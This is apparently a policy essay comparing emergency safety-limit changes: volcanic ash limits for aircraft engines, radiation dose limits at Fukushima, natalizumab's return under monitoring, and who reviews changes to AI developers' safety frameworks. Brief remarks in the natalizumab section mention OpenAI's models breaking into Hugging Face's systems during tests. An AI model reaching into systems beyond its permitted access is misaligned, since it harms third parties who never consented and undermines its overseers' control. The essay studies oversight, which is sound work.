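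The aviation journalist David Learmount recalled in Business Travel News (2011) that the engine makers were "very nervous" about naming a safe level, for legal reasons. A company that endorses a safety figure for its own engines will get much of the blame if one fails, so its consent is stronger evidence that the figure is safe than an airline's.

The evidence for the figure was much weaker. IFALPA wrote in 2011 that ministers had adopted 2 mg under economic pressure and that the value "needs a scientific basis and this has not yet been demonstrated". In CAPA's *Latest statement from CAA Chief Executive* (2010), the chief executive denied that airlines had pushed the CAA into it and said that his organisation had done in 96 hours what often takes years. Both accounts could be true. Even if nobody bent the evidence, the timetable mattered, because a week was too short to test an engine. AIN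 (2010), another aviation outlet, reported that engineers were still struggling in July to explain exactly how ash damages one.

A further weakness was that the limit applied in practice to a forecast, because pilots can't read the concentration of ash from the cockpit. IFALPA noted that the models were said to be accurate only to within a factor of ten either way, so air forecast at 2 mg might contain 0.2 mg or 20 mg. Even a limit that is right for the engine can fail to protect it if the forecast is too low. Forecasts could also be too cautious, since much of the airspace inside a predicted cloud may hold almost no ash.

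The engine makers soon withdrew their support for the figure. In May 2011 the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) deleted a reference to manufacturer-defined tolerance levels from its advice. By 2012 the makers wanted to replace the 2010 concentrations with advice to avoid any ash that was visible or detectable by instruments. EASA moved toward this approach in 2013 after manufacturers raised concerns about damage, according to NBAA (2013), an American business aviation association.

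The decision seems defensible as a temporary measure. The regulators had the consent of the companies that knew the engines best, and they ordered inspections that could have shown the decision was wrong. The new limit was closer to an informed guess, and it needed the further work that followed.

### The corrected chart

Between 2011 and 2013, Clarkson, Majewicz and Mack (2016) re-examined the data behind the Rolls-Royce chart. In *A re-evaluation of the 2010 quantitative understanding of the effects volcanic ash...*, they reworked the original calculations from the damaged engines and compared them with evidence on the eruptions and on visibility in the clouds. They concluded that the 1982 and 1989 flights had probably encountered about 200 mg of ash per cubic metre, not 2,000.

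The 2010 chart had therefore made engines look about ten times more tolerant than they were. Regulators thought the flights that lost all their engines had encountered ash at 1,000 times the new limit, but the real figure was nearer 100 times. The comparison also leaves out exposure time, which matters because an engine can take in a lot of ash during a few minutes in a dense cloud or collect it slowly over many flights through thin ash. Clarkson and colleagues proposed a new chart that plots each engine's exposure time as well as the ash concentration.

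Rolls-Royce later turned this into a limit on the dose, which is the concentration multiplied by the time spent in it. According to Clarkson (2017), in *Volcanic Ash and Aviation*, its large Trent and RB211 engines can take two hours in 2 mg without a significant loss of safety margin:

*0.002 grams per cubic metre × 7,200 seconds = 14.4 gram-seconds per cubic metre*

An hour at 4 mg or ten hours at 0.4 mg gives the same dose. By this measure, the April 2010 limit was too loose in some cases and too strict in others. An engine could spend eight hours at 2 mg over several flights and collect four times the acceptable dose without breaking the limit, although the compulsory inspections might have caught the damage. But the limit would forbid ten minutes at 4 mg, which is only a sixth of the acceptable dose. The time limits in the May band were a step towards the later approach.

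Experience alone supported a lower figure than 14.4. Clarkson and Simpson drew a line just below the smallest plausible dose in any volcanic encounter that had endangered an engine. It came to 6 gram-seconds, or 50 minutes at 2 mg. To justify more, they modelled how ash builds up on the vanes:

*growth of the deposit per second = (share of ash that sticks × ash entering the engine core per second) − (shedding rate × ash already stuck)*

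In thick ash, the deposit builds up so fast that the engine surges before much can fall off. In thin ash, the deposit grows slowly enough that shedding may offset the growth before the deposit chokes the engine. The same total dose therefore does less harm when it is spread over a longer time. For a typical modern engine, the model gave an acceptable dose of about 15 gram-seconds per cubic metre at concentrations up to 5 mg per cubic metre.

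Some independent evidence supports the model. In 2015 NASA and the US Air Force fed volcanic ash into a running engine, and at 10 mg the deposit seemed to level off roughly where the model predicted. But Rolls-Royce keeps the detailed parameters secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot fully check the step from 6 to 15. Data are also still scarce. Researchers had catalogued about 239 encounters between aircraft and ash by the end of 2014, and Clarkson and Simpson suspect that airlines report no more than half of all encounters. By 2024 Rolls-Royce had only ten encounters with enough detail for numerical analysis, along with a handful of engine tests and cases involving sand or dust.

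In 2024 Clarkson also estimated the chance of a disaster within the dose limit. He imagined an aircraft with two engines almost due for an overhaul. It spends an hour at cruising height in the worst kind of ash, near the maximum concentration, then starts its descent almost at once and has to abandon its landing. He multiplied deliberately pessimistic probabilities for each circumstance and got about one in a billion for each planned entry into an ash cloud. Clarkson treated the wear on the two engines as independent, which is doubtful for engines on the same aircraft. If they always wore out together, the probability would be five times higher, though still tiny. Nobody had produced a similar argument in April 2010, when it would have been most useful.

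### The rules now

ICAO now lets airlines decide whether to fly in forecast ash, provided their national regulator accepts their risk assessment. By 2015 most European states had decided against another wholesale airspace closure (AIN, 2015). That year EASA began recommending a risk assessment for any level of forecast ash, including the lowest band. It also requires manufacturers to establish how susceptible newly certified engines are to ash, but sets no minimum tolerance.

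The British limits look similar to those of 2010, but the ceiling has gone, as the CAA's *Managing ash in UK airspace* shows.

| Forecast ash per cubic metre | 20 April 2010 | Late May 2010 | Britain now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 2 mg | Open, with a risk assessment and inspections | Open, with more frequent engine inspections | Open to airlines that have assessed the risk |
| 2 to 4 mg | Closed | Open for a limited time, with the engine maker's guarantee | Open to airlines with a safety case that the CAA accepts |
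| Over 4 mg | Closed | Closed | Open to airlines with such a safety case, some of which must be satisfied that no high-density ash is actually present |

The next Icelandic eruption, of Grímsvötn in May 2011, led airlines to cancel only 900 of 90,000 European flights. The new rules were part of the reason, but the ash also affected a much smaller area. The Met Office's *Clearing the air* estimates that a repeat of the 2010 eruption would now cause about half the disruption.

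Ash forecasts have become more detailed. According to ICAO's *Quantitative Volcanic Ash Concentration Information* (2026), the advisory centres in London and Toulouse have been publishing the chance that ash will exceed 0.2, 2, 5 or 10 mg at each point on a grid since November 2025, and ICAO asked the other seven centres to follow from 26 November 2026. Airlines can use these forecasts to plan a route by the dose their engines can take. Rolls-Royce, which labelled the 2 mg line "A number agreed in 2010" on its 2024 chart, still recommends avoiding ash that pilots can see or satellites can detect.

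## Radiation limits raised at Fukushima

In March 2011 Japan's government let workers at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant receive two and a half times the radiation dose that the law had allowed. Unlike the regulators who had hurriedly rewritten the ash limits a year earlier, it openly asked people to accept more danger, because the alternative was a worse disaster. A month later it also applied a higher limit to schoolchildren, but began to back away from it within six weeks.

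### Limits and reference levels

The sievert measures radiation by the harm it is likely to do, based on the energy the body absorbs, the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs. Most doses are given in thousandths of a sievert, or millisieverts (mSv). According to *Fukushima Nuclear Power Station*, a dose of 250 mSv adds 1 or 2 percentage points to a Japanese person's lifetime chance of developing cancer, which is about 40 per cent without that dose. Larger doses also cause damage soon after exposure, starting with the blood.

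The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice many governments turn into law, sorts exposure into three situations in *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007):

- Planned exposure comes from a source that somebody runs on purpose, such as a power station. Here the ICRP sets dose limits: 1 mSv a year for the public and, for workers, an average of 20 mSv a year over five years with no more than 50 in any one.
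- In an emergency, the authorities choose a reference level between 20 and 100 mSv.
- Existing exposure is already there when the authorities have to decide what to do about it. It includes life on land that an accident has contaminated, and the reference level should be between 1 and 20 mSv a year.

A reference level is a dose that the authorities should generally not plan to let people exceed. They are supposed to keep reducing doses even below that level, and to choose a lower one once hardly anyone exceeds it. Reference levels were unfamiliar in Japanese law before the accident. The Ministry of the Environment's *ICRP Recommendations and Responses of the Japanese Government* explains that the ICRP applied no dose limit to rescuers who were informed volunteers if the benefit to others outweighed their own risk.

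### The limit for emergency workers

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima plant's cooling systems, and the fuel in three reactors melted. The law limited workers to 100 mSv during an emergency. Yasui, a radiation protection official at the health ministry, reports in the presentation *Temporary Increase in the Emergency Exposure Dose Limit* (2014) that the prime minister's office demanded on 14 March that the ministry raise this limit. The next day the ministry raised it to 250 mSv and backdated the change to the 14th. It called the increase "unavoidable due to the circumstances", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser article *Japan hikes legal radiation dose for nuclear workers*.

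The prime minister's office had insisted on an increase, but the ministry chose its size, considering blood damage that appears soon after exposure. A dose of 500 mSv temporarily lowers the white blood cell count and can weaken resistance to infection. The ministry regarded 250 mSv as the lowest dose that damages chromosomes in some of these cells, without clear symptoms. This was a sensible way to keep workers from falling ill during the emergency, but it didn't address the risk of cancer decades later.

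The process for raising the emergency radiation limit was worse than the number itself. Toshiso Kosako, a radiation safety expert at the University of Tokyo who was advising the prime minister, described it in a statement translated in the Asia-Pacific Journal's *20 Millisieverts for Children and Kosako Toshiso's Resignation* (2012). In January 2011, after several years of discussion, the government's radiation advisers had recommended an emergency limit of either 500 mSv or 1 sievert. Two months later, ministers asked them about 250 mSv, a figure Kosako could find only in 40- or 50-year-old guidelines for siting power stations. The advisers called it appropriate, then began discussing 500 mSv again. They did this by email, and Kosako compared it to a game of "whack-a-mole".

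Six workers exceeded the new limit. *Relationship between haematological data and radiation doses of TEPCO workers* reports that two of them received more than 500 mSv. Most of the dose came from radioactive material inside their bodies, and TEPCO, which runs the plant, later concluded that they could have stayed below 250 mSv if they had worn their masks properly. Of the about 19,000 people who worked on the emergency, another 168 received doses between the old limit and the new one.

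The increase soon led to pressure for another. The health ministry counted emergency and ordinary doses together, so a worker who had reached his dose limit at Fukushima could not go back to another nuclear plant. On 1 April the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which regulated the plants, proposed counting the two separately. It expected about 320 workers to pass 100 mSv and 1,600 to pass 50 mSv, which would leave other plants short of staff. The health ministry refused because a dose does the same harm whatever the reason for it. But on 28 April it partly gave way and let former emergency workers exceed the ordinary annual limit of 50 mSv, provided they stayed within 100 mSv over five years. An expert panel later reported in the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Expert Meeting on the Long-term Healthcare etc. of Workers* (2015) that losing the 174 workers who had passed 100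 mSv had not significantly affected staffing elsewhere.

The ministry issued the higher limit as an exemption that applied only at Fukushima Daiichi and would lapse when the government declared the nuclear emergency over. It withdrew the exemption much sooner. By August no worker was receiving more than 18.3 mSv a month, and the ministry argued that a new worker could receive that dose for six months without exceeding the old limit of 100 mSv. Six months at that rate is actually 110 mSv, though few workers would have received the maximum every month. From 1 November the old limit applied again to new workers unless they were handling cooling system failures or similar problems.

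On 16 December the government announced that the reactors were stable, and the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare abolished the exemption the same day. Its *Publication and enforcement of the Ministerial Ordinance for abolishment of exemption* (2011) kept the higher limit until 30 April 2012 for about 50 TEPCO employees, because they had already passed 100 mSv and had skills that nobody else could supply.

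### A higher limit written in advance

Yasui noted that politicians had initiated both the increase and the reduction of the limit. To prevent this in a future accident, he wanted the government to decide beforehand how the limit could change, and to set conditions clear enough for officials to apply quickly with incomplete information. Japan has had such a rule since April 2016.

Under the 2015 panel's scheme, the health minister may set an exceptional limit of up to 250 mSv if the 100 mSv limit is too hard to keep, and should set a 250 mSv limit immediately if a nuclear emergency begins or is very likely. Only the plant's designated emergency staff may work under the exceptional limit, and everyone else stays within the ordinary limits. Employers must train these staff beforehand and agree the terms in their contracts. The minister must withdraw the exceptional limit as early as possible,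 even if the official emergency is still in force.

Setting the higher limit in advance means that nobody has to choose a number during a meltdown. It also rules out a further increase to 500 millisieverts. But the panel judged that 250 would be enough because it had been enough in one accident, which involved several reactors. A limit that takes effect automatically could also allow people to be exposed to more radiation than a smaller accident requires, unless the minister lowers it quickly.

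Members of the public raised other objections, which the ministry answered in its *Opinions on the Draft Ministerial Ordinance to Revise Part of the Ordinance* (2015). One thought 250 mSv was too low, because the workers who exceeded it at Fukushima included people essential to the response. The ministry replied that masks would have protected them. Others thought it was too high and accused the panel of ignoring cancer. The ministry pointed to a separate rule that keeps a worker's career dose below 1 sievert. That rule limits the long-term risk but doesn't make a sudden dose of 250 mSv harmless.

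Critics' most difficult objection was that the rules did not guarantee workers a free choice, because employers only had to consider their wishes "as much as possible". The ministry answered that employers and workers make contracts as equals, but this is doubtful when an employer can end a worker's career. The ministry's better answer was the nuclear regulator's plan to require a written statement of willingness before anyone does emergency work. Workers asked to sign before an accident at least have time to think and can decline without abandoning colleagues.

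### Twenty millisieverts in the playground

On 19 April 2011 the education ministry issued an interim policy for schools in Fukushima prefecture outside the evacuation areas. If radiation in a playground was below 3.8 microsieverts an hour, the school could use it normally. (A microsievert is a thousandth of a millisievert.) At or above that level, the school was to restrict outdoor activity, for example to about an hour a day in the playground.

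The ministry derived 3.8 from a dose of 20 mSv a year. A leaflet for parents, *保護者の皆様へ*, explained that the calculation assumed a child who spent 8 hours a day outdoors and 16 in a wooden building. The figures fit if the building cuts the radiation to about 40 per cent of the outdoor level:

*(3.8 × 8 hours + 3.8 × 0.4 × 16 hours) × 365 days ≈ 20,000 microsieverts = 20 mSv*

The calculation was cautious in assuming that children spend eight hours outdoors every day, since few do. It was less cautious about radioactive material that children might swallow or breathe in. Yamamoto (2011) reported in *Fukushima and Hiroshima* that officials told parents such material accounted for only about 2 per cent of the 20 mSv, but then admitted that they had made no assumptions about contaminated food.

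Kosako announced his resignation on 29 April. He was an unlikely critic, since he had testified for the government against atomic bomb survivors who wanted it to recognise more illnesses as radiation-related. He argued that schools running a normal timetable needed the normal standard of 1 mSv a year, or 5 in exceptional cases. He might have accepted 10 for a few months if the government had warned the public and taken special measures. He wrote that very few even of Japan's 84,000 radiation workers received 20 mSv in a year.

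By then 34,000 people had signed a petition against the 20 mSv figure. On 2 May about 350 parents and other residents met officials in Tokyo and put soil from a school playground in front of them. An official from the Nuclear Safety Commission, which was supposed to be advising on the matter, said the commission had not approved the figure. Sachiko Sato, from a town in the prefecture, asked, "Who on earth has determined this standard?" Ten days later the Japan Medical Association said the scientific basis for the figure was unclear.

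On 23 May, 70 parents and 650 supporters gathered outside the education ministry. According to Friends of the Earth Japan's *MEXT Building Circled by a Human Chain*, officials told them that the ministry did not consider 20 mSv a safety standard, and the protesters asked for that statement in writing. Four days later, the ministry announced that it would aim to keep children's dose at school to 1 mSv or less that year. It gave every school dosimeters and offered to help pay for treating playground soil where radiation reached 1 microsievert an hour (MEXT, 2011).

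MEXT did not formally abandon the old figure, and still described 1 to 20 mSv as its guide. The new aim was also a smaller reduction than it looked, because the 20 mSv covered the whole day and the 1 mSv covered only time at school. *Radiation Exposure Limits Reduced* (Philomena, 2011) reports that in late August the ministry set a standard of less than 1 mSv a year at school.

### The case for the school figure

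One can argue that the education ministry never raised a limit. The public limit of 1 mSv a year applies to planned exposure, and exposure from the accident was unplanned. The radioactive material was already on the ground, and the ICRP had said on 21 March that governments could consider reference levels of 1 to 20 mSv a year for the public after such an emergency. The reactors were not yet stable, but the ICRP allowed one area to move to the post-accident range while another remained under the emergency range. The health ministry relied on this in a parallel notice for nurseries, *福島県内の保育所等の園舎・園庭等の利用判断における暫定的考え方について* (2011).

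A stricter limit could also have done harm by closing schools or driving families from their homes. Evacuation kills people, especially the old and the ill, and a good limit has to take that into account. *A message to Fukushima*, a review that strongly criticizes strict radiation limits, blames the government's 1 mSv limit and the fear it caused for more than 1,600 deaths. That is too simple, because the government had ordered people out of the area around the plant in March and used 20 mSv, not 1 mSv, to decide which further areas to evacuate.

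Governments are meant to choose a figure within the ICRP's range, but not every figure in it is equally good. The ministry applied the top of the range to children, who are more sensitive to radiation than adults. Its policy called for schools to keep doses as low as possible, but it gave a school just below 3.8 microsieverts an hour little reason to reduce them.

Besides evacuation, another alternative was to treat the contaminated soil. On 27 April, eight days after the policy appeared, the city of Koriyama scraped the surface off a school playground, according to Fukushima Medical University's *FUKUSHIMA Lives on the Line*. On 11 May, the ministry recommended either burying the top layer of soil in one place or swapping it with the cleaner soil underneath. If the ministry had announced the soil work and its funding in April, 20 mSv might have been defensible as a ceiling for the few weeks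 the work would take. Parents instead saw a limit twenty times the ordinary one and no plan for reducing it.

### Who took the risk, and for how long

| | Emergency workers | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Who bore the risk | Adults working at the plant | Children, including those in nurseries |
| Consent | Through their jobs; the explicit safeguards came later | None from the children, and no formal say for parents |
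| Alternative | Too few people to control the reactors | Cleaning the soil, closing playgrounds or moving families |
| End | When the emergency was over, though the ministry acted sooner | The end of the summer holidays |
| Whether anyone had foreseen the value | The law said 100; 250 came from old siting guidelines | Within the ICRP's range, but new to Japanese law |

The emergency justified the workers' higher limit because workers who took a higher dose helped to stop the accident from getting worse for everyone, including the children. This justification did not extend to the schools' figure, since exposing children did nothing to control the reactors. The accident had contaminated the playgrounds, but the ministry still had to justify leaving the soil there.

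The two measures also had different kinds of end point. The workers' exemption was tied to the state of the reactors, and once they were stable there was no more reason for it. The school policy was set to end in late August, but the soil would be no safer by then unless somebody had removed it. A fixed date is useful because it forces officials to review a decision, but it does not specify what has to improve in the meantime.

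Official reviewers have judged the workers' limit more favorably than the government's protection of the public. The 2015 panel called 250 mSv "conservative, yet appropriate", but the health ministry had appointed the panel to review the ministry's own decision. The Japanese parliament's commission of inquiry concluded in 2012 that the government and its regulators were not fully committed to protecting public health and safety.

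The school decision gave residents good reason to think so. Yamamoto reported that when Kosako resigned, people in the contaminated areas concluded that the danger must be real if such a prominent expert objected. The government could hardly reassure them while its own agencies disagreed in public about who had approved the figure. Some politicians suspected that the attacks on the figure were part of a plot to remove the prime minister. Some critics may have had that motive, but it had no bearing on whether the playgrounds were safe.

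Better science alone would not have settled either dispute. *Re-establishment of post-accident procedures for setting emergency dose limits* (2019) reports that leading countries use widely different emergency limits for workers, and concludes that setting one requires social consensus as well as a scientific basis. In 2015, Japan sought that consensus on the limit for its nuclear workers by holding public meetings and publishing replies to objections. In April 2011, parents in Fukushima were told the limit for their children only after it had been set, and had to go to Tokyo to ask how it had been chosen.

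## Natalizumab: a withdrawn drug allowed back under conditions

Patients who take natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, accept a small risk of a deadly brain infection for their own benefit, whereas Fukushima's workers accepted extra radiation to protect other people. The drug's makers withdrew it in February 2005, three months after it went on sale in the United States. The halt lasted 15 months and ended only after an outside study and a public hearing.

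### The drug and the infection

In multiple sclerosis (MS), the immune system attacks the coating of nerve fibres in the brain and spinal cord. *Natalizumab (Tysabri) for Multiple Sclerosis* (2006), a briefing document by the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reports that most patients begin with relapses (attacks of symptoms followed by some recovery) and that about half of these patients enter a slow, continuing decline within ten years. Natalizumab, which Biogen Idec and Elan sold as Tysabri, is an antibody that patients receive by infusion every four weeks. It attaches to white blood cells and probably works by keeping them out of the brain and spinal cord.

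The FDA approved natalizumab on 23 November 2004, using the first year of results from two-year trials. Earlier MS drugs had needed two years of evidence, but natalizumab had cut relapses by about two thirds, roughly twice the effect of the standard drugs. *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, a later presentation by FDA officials Jones and Katz, reports that only about 1,100 MS patients had taken the drug for a year or more.

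In February 2005 Biogen told the FDA that two trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables the patient. Most adults carry the JC virus without harm, but it causes PML when the immune system fails to control it and it destroys the cells that make the nerve coating. Natalizumab works by keeping immune cells out of the brain, which probably also allows the virus to cause PML.

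Both patients had taken natalizumab for more than two years, together with another MS drug, interferon beta. One died. Biogen withdrew natalizumab on 28 February after talks with the FDA, which also stopped the clinical trials. By then about 7,000 patients had received up to three doses outside the trials. If the FDA had waited for the two-year results, it would probably have learned of the infections before the drug went on sale.

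### The search for more cases

Biogen rechecked its trial records and found a third case, a man with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder for which Biogen was also testing the drug. His doctors had mistaken his PML for a brain tumour, and he had died. Other cases could have been missed, so doctors re-examined as many trial patients as they could.

The neuroradiologist Tarek Yousry and his colleagues published the results in March 2006. According to a National Institutes of Health press release, *Evaluation of Patients Treated With Natalizumab Finds No New Cases of Progressive* (2006), doctors took a history from 3,116 people who had received natalizumab, examined them and scanned their brains. They referred 44 people with suspicious findings to a committee of three outside experts, including Yousry. The committee confirmed no new cases of PML. It ruled out the disease in 43 of the 44 but lacked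 the test results it needed to rule it out in the other patient.

Three cases among 3,116 patients is a risk of about 1 in 1,000. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000, so the true figure could plausibly have been as low as 1 in 5,000 or as high as 1 in 360. The patients had taken the drug for 17.9 months on average, and nobody knew the risk of longer treatment.

In the FDA's figures, both MS cases were among the roughly 1,070 MS trial patients who had received at least 24 infusions, or about two years of treatment. That is nearly 2 per 1,000, which hints that the risk rises with time, though two cases are too few to establish it.

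The study was fairly independent of the companies. The companies paid for the examinations and scans, but government laboratories tested the patients' spinal fluid. Three Biogen employees sat on the expert committee, but they could not vote and had to leave during its closed sessions.

### What patients stood to gain

Two-year results were available by 2006. In the trial of natalizumab alone, patients had 0.76 relapses a year on a placebo and 0.25 on the drug. Disability worsened in 29 per cent of patients on the placebo and 17 per cent of those on natalizumab. When patients added natalizumab to interferon, the difference in worsening disability was only 6 percentage points. The neurologist Richard Tenser wrote to the *New England Journal of Medicine* that doctors should weigh this benefit of 6 to 12 per cent against the 1 in 1,000 risk of PML.

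On these figures, if 1,000 patients took natalizumab alone for two years instead of a placebo, one would expect:

- about 1,000 fewer relapses
- about 120 fewer patients whose disability got worse
- about one case of PML, although the interval allowed for nearly three

This trade-off looks better than it was for most patients, because they could take a standard drug instead of a placebo, and those drugs already cut relapses by about 30 per cent. Relapses also usually pass, at least in part, whereas PML is often fatal. The FDA pointed out that many people with MS have a fairly mild illness, for whom any risk of PML might be unacceptable, which made it harder to decide which patients should have the drug than to decide that some should.

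### The public hearing

The FDA consulted a committee of outside advisers, which met in public on 7 and 8 March 2006. The agency asked them whether the benefit was real, whether they needed more data, which patients should be eligible and what monitoring was essential. The FDA had already relaxed its restrictions before the hearing by letting one clinical trial resume in February.

Wray wrote in *PR View* that more than 40 patients came, mostly to ask for the drug back. BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, reported three hours of public testimony before a crowd that spilled into the hallways. Pamela Clark, a patient who had paid her own way from Salt Lake City, said that "we also understand the risks of doing nothing". The family of Anita Smith, who had died of PML while taking natalizumab, opposed its return. A doctor who had treated one of the patients who died said that the patient's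 MS diagnosis had never been clearly established, and called her enrolment in the trial "incomprehensible".

The testimony showed how much some patients valued natalizumab, but not how common their experience was. Patients who had died from the drug could not testify, and those who had done well on it had the most reason to come.

The committee voted 12–0 to let natalizumab return. Its chairman, Karl Kieburtz, said it was "likely we are going to see deaths", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Backs Biogen Drug* (2006). Members voted 7–5 against restricting the drug to patients for whom other drugs had failed.

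Monitoring became stricter during the review. Biogen had first proposed a voluntary programme, but the FDA thought it should be compulsory, and the company agreed before the hearing. Committee members also wanted monthly reports on the checks done before each infusion, according to Pink Sheet's *Tysabri Registry Monthly Reports And Patient Checklist Follow-Up Advised*.

On 5 June the FDA allowed sales to resume. It generally recommended the drug only for patients who had responded poorly to other treatments or could not tolerate them, partly siding with the committee's minority. An official acknowledged that deaths would continue, as FDAnews (2006) reported.

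Biogen had to apply for the drug's return and produce the evidence, and the FDA could refuse. By contrast, when OpenAI restarted training after the Hugging Face break-in, it decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough. The FDA also admitted that people would die, so later deaths alone would not show that its decision had been wrong. The decision would have been wrong if PML turned out to be much more common than the FDA had assumed, or the drug's benefit smaller.

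### The conditions

Americans could get natalizumab only through a programme called TOUCH. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* and the presentation by Jones and Katz describe how it worked:

1. The doctor and patient register and confirm that they understand the risks. The doctor confirms that the patient has MS, and the patient should not take other drugs that weaken the immune system.
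2. The patient has a brain scan before treatment, because the symptoms of PML can look like those of MS and doctors need something to compare later scans with.
3. Biogen supplies the drug only to registered centres. Before every infusion, staff give the patient a leaflet about the risks and go through a checklist. If any answer suggests a problem, they withhold the infusion unless the prescribing doctor specifically permits it.
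4. The centre returns the checklist to Biogen. If it does not, Biogen stops sending the drug for that patient, with some allowances.
5. The doctor examines the patient three and six months after the first infusion, then every six months, and reports the results to Biogen. The doctor must also renew the authorisation every six months.
6. Biogen and Elan report to the FDA on how the programme is working and submit any proposed changes.

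The fourth step made the programme hard to ignore, because a centre that skipped the paperwork would run out of the drug. The programme's weakness was that the companies selling natalizumab also ran it.

New safeguards were the main justification for the drug's return, but nobody had shown that they would prevent PML. The FDA said in June 2006 that there was no known way to prevent or cure it. Keeping patients off other immune-weakening drugs was a reasonable precaution, because all three known cases had involved natalizumab combined with such drugs. However, the FDA did not know whether natalizumab alone was safer. The programme could help doctors catch PML early and stop the drug, and it could let the FDA count the cases.

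### More cases and a better estimate

In 2009 Biogen's head of drug safety put the risk at about 1.2 per 10,000 patients, according to Practical Neurology, roughly an eighth of the 2006 estimate. The number of cases then rose quickly. The table combines the 2006 study with worldwide counts from *Natalizumab (Tysabri▼)*, a British safety notice, and from two FDA announcements (2011, 2012).

| Date | Cases of PML | Patients treated | Cases per 1,000 |
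|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 study of trial patients | 3 | 3,116 | 1.0 |
| January 2010 | 31 | About 66,000 | 0.5 |
| February 2011 | 102 | 82,732 | 1.2 |
| January 2012 | 201 | About 96,582 | 2.1 |

The early figures were low largely because many patients had only recently started treatment. By 2011 the FDA put the risk at 0.3 per 1,000 for patients who had received up to 24 infusions, but 1.5 per 1,000 for those who had received 25 to 36. A programme full of new patients would therefore look safe for a couple of years, whatever its long-term risk. If the FDA had relaxed the conditions in 2009 because of these early results, it would have done so just before the higher risk from longer treatment became clear.

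Researchers also identified risk factors besides long treatment. These were earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system and antibodies to the JC virus, which show past exposure to it. The FDA cleared a blood test for these antibodies in January 2012. Bloomgren, Richman and colleagues (2012), in *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, estimated about 11 cases per 1,000 among patients with all three risk factors, and no more than 0.09 per 1,000 among patients without antibodies. The average of 1 in 1,000 had combined groups whose risks differed more than a hundredfold.

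Doctors can now use the antibody level to decide who should start the drug and who should stop. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) reports recommendations to test patients about every six months and stop treatment if the level passes a set value. Patients with antibodies who stay on the drug should have a brain scan every three or four months. Patients who test negative need repeat tests, because in one study about 11 per cent of patients who began without antibodies developed them during treatment.

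Regulators have both loosened and tightened the rules. The FDA extended the drug's use to Crohn's disease in 2008 and has since allowed infusions at home, but the restricted programme remains. In July 2026 the FDA changed the reporting timetable for Tyruko, a near-copy of the drug, to count PML cases accurately across all versions. In Europe, natalizumab is for adults with highly active MS who have tried another treatment or whose disease is severe and fast-moving, according to Sandoz's *European Union Risk Management Plan* (2026).

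### Was the FDA right?

Bringing natalizumab back seems to have been right, although the risk was higher than the FDA had been told. Glenn and colleagues give a worldwide rate of 3.43 per 1,000 as of February 2024, above the 2006 interval. The two figures are not directly comparable, since patients now take the drug for much longer. Biogen's *Safety considerations* reports that 55 per cent of its 23,190 American patients in March 2025 had taken it for more than five years. But nobody in 2006 had the long-term figure, which a patient considering a treatment that might last for years would have wanted.

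At least 873 people have developed PML on natalizumab. If about 70 per cent survived, as some studies suggest, around 260 died. Some of those who fell ill before 2012 would probably have avoided the drug if the antibody test had existed. The benefit still looks larger than the harm for most patients, but not for those whose risk of PML is 11 per 1,000. That risk is too high to accept for 120 fewer patients with worsening disability, especially when other drugs are available.

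The FDA could tell this because the monitoring recorded how many people took natalizumab, for how long, and how many fell ill. Without those figures, 201 cases would have been alarming but hard to interpret. Jones and Katz credit the nearly complete follow-up with revealing the risk factors. However, TOUCH covers only the United States, and the worldwide counts also drew on data from other countries.

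It is less clear whether the checks themselves save lives. Jones and Katz ended their presentation with the question "Does it really help?" Patients whose doctors find PML before symptoms appear do better, but some of that advantage may arise because their outcomes are measured from an earlier point in the disease. Every American patient is in the programme, so there is no comparable group outside it.

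Part of the original justification has also weakened. At the 2006 hearing, the FDA's Robert Temple argued that no alternative seemed as good. Ocrelizumab, a newer MS drug, now appears to work about as well, with a PML risk orders of magnitude lower. Even if the FDA's decision was right in 2006, it may be a poor reason to start a high-risk patient on natalizumab today.

### When other people bear the risk

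Natalizumab's patients bore the main risk and received the main benefit, and each could refuse the drug. Their consent was imperfect, because the first patients after the drug's return accepted an estimated risk of 1 in 1,000, which was too low for some of them. By contrast, Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's tests before the models broke into its systems, and a form signed by OpenAI's customers would not have protected it. At a hearing on whether to restart AI training, customers could explain what they stood to gain, but they could not accept the risk for anyone else, so the hearing would also need to include people who might be harmed without using the model.

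The harms also came one patient at a time, so the FDA could revise its warnings as the case count rose from 31 to 102 to 201, and it could have stopped sales again. This kind of monitoring is much less useful against a failure that could injure thousands of people at once, because the first case might be the disaster that the halt was supposed to prevent.

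## Who reviews a change to an AI developer's safety framework

No outsider has to agree before an AI developer relaxes its own safety framework, whereas Biogen needed the FDA's consent to bring natalizumab back. Several outsiders will learn of the change, and some can act afterwards. Inside the company, the chief executive can reject a proposal. Policy changes at Anthropic also need the board's approval in advance, while OpenAI's board can reverse a change after it is made.

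### OpenAI's written procedure

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second safety document alongside its Preparedness Framework, to meet new legal duties in California and the European Union. Under the new document's amendment procedure, the Safety Advisory Group, the executive leadership or any of five senior officers, including the general counsel, may propose a change. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates are needed. If a change is material, OpenAI presents it to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for complying with the EU code. OpenAI publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

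The "Update and approval process" section of OpenAI's safety framework doesn't specify who approves changes. The directors receive material changes "for oversight", which could mean that they can veto a change or only that they hear about it, possibly after it has taken effect. OpenAI may ask outside experts about a model's risks or safeguards, but it doesn't have to ask them about a change to the framework.

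When OpenAI accepts the risk of a model, it must record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. After an incident, a reviewer with access to that record could check whether any of those conditions had occurred, instead of relying on reasons the company thought of later.

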